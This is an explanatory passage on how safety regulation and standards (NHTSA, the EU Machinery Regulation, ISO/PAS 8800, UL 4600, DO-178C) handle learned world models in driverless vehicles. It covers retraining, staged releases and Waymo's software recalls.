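Federal officials have so far made proposals and plans. In June, NHTSA proposed dropping the requirement for a brake pedal in vehicles that no human will ever drive. In July, its head Jonathan Morrison described plans for standards on "behavioral competencies", with tests to measure them. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that officials hope to finish before the end of President Trump's term. On 3 September, the US Department of Transportation again promised the first such standards in the national strategy described in *Trump’s Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*.

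Morrison wants a manufacturer to know "with certainty" whether its vehicle complies. Fixed tests provide that certainty, but a manufacturer can train a world model on them. The results would then be weak evidence of how the vehicle performs on other streets, unless NHTSA varied the scenes or kept some of them secret.

### The EU Machinery Regulation

Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 is due to replace the current Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It adds safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour using machine learning approaches" to the categories that need a notified body. This also applies to machines with such systems built in, but only for those systems.

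The regulation doesn't define "self-evolving". The term could cover only systems that keep learning in service, which would exclude a world model with frozen weights, or it could cover any behaviour that comes from training. The broader reading seems closer to the purpose of the rule, since weights are just as hard to inspect after training stops, but a maker should settle the question with a notified body before basing a design on either reading.

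The category is also limited to systems that ensure a safety function. It would probably exclude a world model that plans a robot arm's movements while a conventional safety stop protects against accidents, but on the broad reading it would include a latent safety filter that decides when the arm must stop.

The control system of a self-evolving machine must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time. The maker must also provide for records of safety-related decisions to be kept for a year and a log of safety software versions to be kept for five years. These records would help an investigator identify which weights were running at the time of an injury.

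### What the sector standards ask of a learned component

**ISO/PAS 8800**, published in December 2024, supplements the car industry's ISO 26262 and ISO 21448. Under it, the maker derives safety requirements for the AI system, manages the data, tests the system, argues that the remaining risk is reasonable, and monitors the system after release. Its scope, reproduced in BSI's *Road vehicles*, covers machine learning in general but not the details of particular methods, such as deep neural networks.

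The scope also excludes the development of AI elements that aren't part of the vehicle, and the document has no specific guidelines for AI-based software tools. So it covers the world model on board the delivery vehicle but largely excludes the copies used to train and test the policy. A worked example in BSI's *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for ML components* (2025) applies the framework to object detection, which is an easier case than a world model because a reviewer can look at an image and say which objects are in it.

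**UL 4600**, first published in 2020, is a voluntary standard for products such as driverless vehicles. It requires a safety case and an independent assessment of it, but sets no pass mark for driving. It includes long lists of prompts for the maker to consider, covering topics such as machine learning and the prediction of other road users' behaviour. The maker also chooses indicators that would show in service that a claim in the safety case is false. For the delivery vehicle, one indicator could be how often a person emerges from a space that the model had rated almost certainly empty.

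**ISO 10218:2025** covers industrial robots in one part and the installations around them in another. It requires protective functions, such as stopping the arm or limiting its speed, and specifies how reliably they must work. A learned planner can propose movements as long as these functions can override it, much as the emergency brake can override the delivery vehicle's world model. But the standard doesn't include a test that an assessor could use to check whether the planner's predictions are right.

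None of the three mentions world models in its scope. UL 4600's prompts on prediction come closest, and evidence about rollouts would fit there.

### Fixed objectives against a safety case

DO-178C sets the same 71 objectives for every level A program, whereas in a safety case the maker chooses the claims, the argument and much of the evidence. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the UN text, notes that the text uses a safety case rather than a single performance threshold.

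A fixed list is valuable mainly because makers can't tailor it to the evidence they already have. A British military accident shows the danger of letting them do so. In 2006 a Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board, although the fleet had a recently completed safety case. The official review by Charles Haddon-Cave found that the people preparing the safety case had assumed the aircraft was safe and had missed the hazards that mattered. A maker that believes in its world model could easily write a safety case with the same flaws.

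The argument for safety cases is that no list of objectives can anticipate every new hazard. For example, DO-178C has no objective about people hidden by vans, so a manufacturer could work through every objective without considering them. A safety case must also explain why the evidence supports the claim. DO-178C leaves that reasoning implicit, so Holloway and Graydon had to reconstruct it.

For the delivery vehicle, one claim might be that it can stop for anyone who comes out from behind a van. The argument would be that a conventional rule slows the vehicle near anything that blocks the sensor's view, and the evidence would be track tests and the verified code. A critic could reply that the sensor sees under a high van, so the vehicle treats the space behind the van as visible. Safety engineers call such an objection a defeater. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield,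 Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) offers standard forms for defeaters and for arguments about systems that change over time.

An assessor could combine the two approaches by requiring a safety case and fixing some of its contents in advance, such as separate results for each dangerous scene and a test of whether predictions respond to braking. The maker could add other evidence but could not leave these out.

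### Retraining and impact analysis

Suppose an aircraft maker raises the flap speed limit from 200 to 210 knots. Under DO-178C, the team gives each changed item a new version number and analyzes the impact of the change. Engineers trace the changed requirement to one line of code and its tests, and check whether the change affects timing or data that other functions use. They repeat the affected work and keep the rest of the evidence.

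That method depends on knowing what a change can't affect, so it saves little work when retraining can alter every weight. According to a UN paper summarised on GlobalAutoRegs, a regulated safety system that has been retrained is a new version and must be verified, validated and assessed again. The maker must then release it under UN Regulation No. 156, which governs software updates.

Configuration management still works, but there are more items to control. The maker has to document the recordings, labels, training code, settings and random starting values used to train each version. It should also archive the weights, because retraining on different processors may not reproduce them exactly.

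### One update of the delivery vehicle

Suppose the maker adds 5,000 recordings of people emerging from behind parked vans and retrains the whole network, without changing its structure.

| Evidence | After the update | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard assessment | Keep | The vehicle has the same functions and streets |
| DO-178C evidence for the inference code | Keep | Only the file of weights has changed |
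| DO-178C evidence for the emergency brake | Keep | The brake doesn't use the weights |
| Review of the training data | Extend | The new recordings change the mix of scenes |
| Match between trained and onboard versions | Repeat | Rounding differences depend on the weights |
| Tests of rollouts, actions and rare scenes | Repeat in full | Any prediction may have changed |
| Proofs about the network | Repeat | Each proof holds for one set of weights |
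| Whole-vehicle tests | Repeat | The policy now compares different rollouts |

After the network is updated, miles driven with the old version lose much of their value as evidence, and so do any comparisons with track tests that supported using the network as a simulator.

The maker might freeze the encoder and retrain only the dynamics model, so that earlier tests of where the encoder places pedestrians still count as evidence. But if the encoder discards the information that a van is blocking the view, the dynamics model can't learn to allow for the blocked view, and the update may not work.

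An update can also reduce the total number of failures while making the vehicle more dangerous for some road users. Suppose the old model fails in 40 of 10,000 dangerous test scenes. The new one corrects 30 of those failures but fails in 15 scenes that the old one handled. The total falls to 25, but if most of the new failures involve cyclists at dusk, the update has made the street more dangerous for them. An assessor should therefore ask for a list of the newly failed scenes.

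After these tests, a staged release adds evidence from real streets. In the first stage, the new model can run on all 100 vehicles without controlling them, while the old one drives. At eight hours a day, the vehicles log 24,000 hours in 30 days. If a pedestrian steps out from behind a van once in 1,000 hours, the maker can compare the new model's predictions with about 24 real cases. This adds almost no risk, but it can't show what would have happened if the vehicles had made the manoeuvres the new model favoured.

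Next, the new model could drive five vehicles, a twentieth of the fleet, for two weeks. Those 560 hours would probably include at most one pedestrian stepping out from behind a van, so this stage can't confirm the fix. By the rule of three, two weeks without a failure would show only that failures happen less than about once in 190 hours. The stage can still catch a frequent new fault, such as braking for shadows, before it affects the rest of the fleet.

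The maker also needs to be able to restore an earlier version. Airbus fixed most of its A320s in 2025 by restoring earlier software. The delivery vehicle's old weights are still supported by their own evidence, but restoring them would bring back the old fault, so the vehicle would have to slow down near vans again.

### Waymo's recalls

Waymo's recent recalls show what can happen when a maker is allowed to deploy a fix without prior approval. They concern the behaviour of the whole driving system, so they are evidence about updates rather than about world models in particular.

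In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo described vehicles that stopped for a school bus and then moved off while its lights were still flashing or its stop arm was still out. Waymo had finished installing new software on 17 November 2025, more than three weeks before it filed the report. Almost a year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the fix had worked. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query*, most of the reported incidents happened after the fix. The fix didn't end the problem, though the failure rate may still have fallen, since a larger fleet and closer attention would both produce more reports.

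The second case began in April 2026, when Waymo vehicles drove past ramp closure signs into freeway construction zones. Insurance Journal's *Waymo Recalls Thousands of Robotaxis Over Risk of Entering Construction Zones* (2026) reports more than a dozen incidents in California and Arizona.

- **11 April:** One of these incidents happens. Neowin's *Waymo recalls self driving software after cars enter closed freeway work zones* reports that a Waymo safety committee began reviewing it on 20 April.
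- **8 June:** Waymo decides to recall the software, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The recall covers 3,871 vehicles.
- **16 to 29 June:** Waymo installs the new software, as NHTSA's updated copy of the report records.
- **November:** California bars the robotaxis from freeways. It says three of them drove into restricted construction zones near Burlingame, and calls them an "imminent hazard to public safety". Within days, Waymo files two more recalls, one for closed freeway lanes and one for junctions where people direct the traffic.

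Waymo reported no collisions or injuries from the closed-lane problem and was still developing a remedy when it filed, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo filed two NHTSA software recalls covering its robotaxis*. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) gives the number of vehicles as 4,488, the whole driverless fleet.

The June update reached the last vehicle 11 weeks after the April incident, which is fast by the standards of aviation, where the 737 MAX stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. But the new recall suggests that the June software didn't cover every way of entering a closed lane. An outside reviewer might have asked about the missing cases, although nobody can know whether that would have prevented the later incidents.

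### Weighing delay against unreviewed changes

Delaying an update can also hurt people. While the maker reviews a fix for the problem with parked vans, its vehicles keep driving past them with the old model. If the maker takes the vehicles off the road instead, human drivers may make the deliveries, and they may crash more often.

A rough calculation shows what the choice depends on. Suppose the old fault causes one collision in 100,000 hours. The fleet drives 24,000 hours during a 30-day review, so waiting costs:

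24,000 / 100,000 = 0.24 expected collisions

Now suppose the maker releases the update at once, and there is a 5% chance that it contains a new fault that causes one collision in 10,000 hours. If the maker takes 60 days to notice, the expected cost is:

0.05 × 48,000 / 10,000 = 0.24 collisions

With these invented figures, releasing the update quickly and reviewing it first are equally bad, assuming that the update fixes the old fault and that a review would have found the new one. Quick release would be the better choice if the old fault were more dangerous, and review would be better if the new fault were harder to notice.

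The maker can often improve on both by restricting the vehicle first and retraining later. Waymo did this when it found that its vehicles might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. According to NHTSA (2026), it had tightened the weather limits and updated the maps for every affected vehicle by 20 April 2026. The permanent fix was still in development when Waymo filed the recall in May.

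The delivery vehicle's maker could likewise lower the speed limit near vans through the conventional safety system. Engineers can trace that change and review it much faster than a new set of weights. If the lower limit prevented nine in ten of the collisions, the expected number during a 30-day review would fall from 0.24 to 0.024. This works only for faults that the maker can describe in a rule. Vehicles can easily avoid or slow down for floods, freeways and parked vans. But if the model misjudged cyclists in poor light for no reason anyone could identify, the maker might have to stop all deliveries at dusk.
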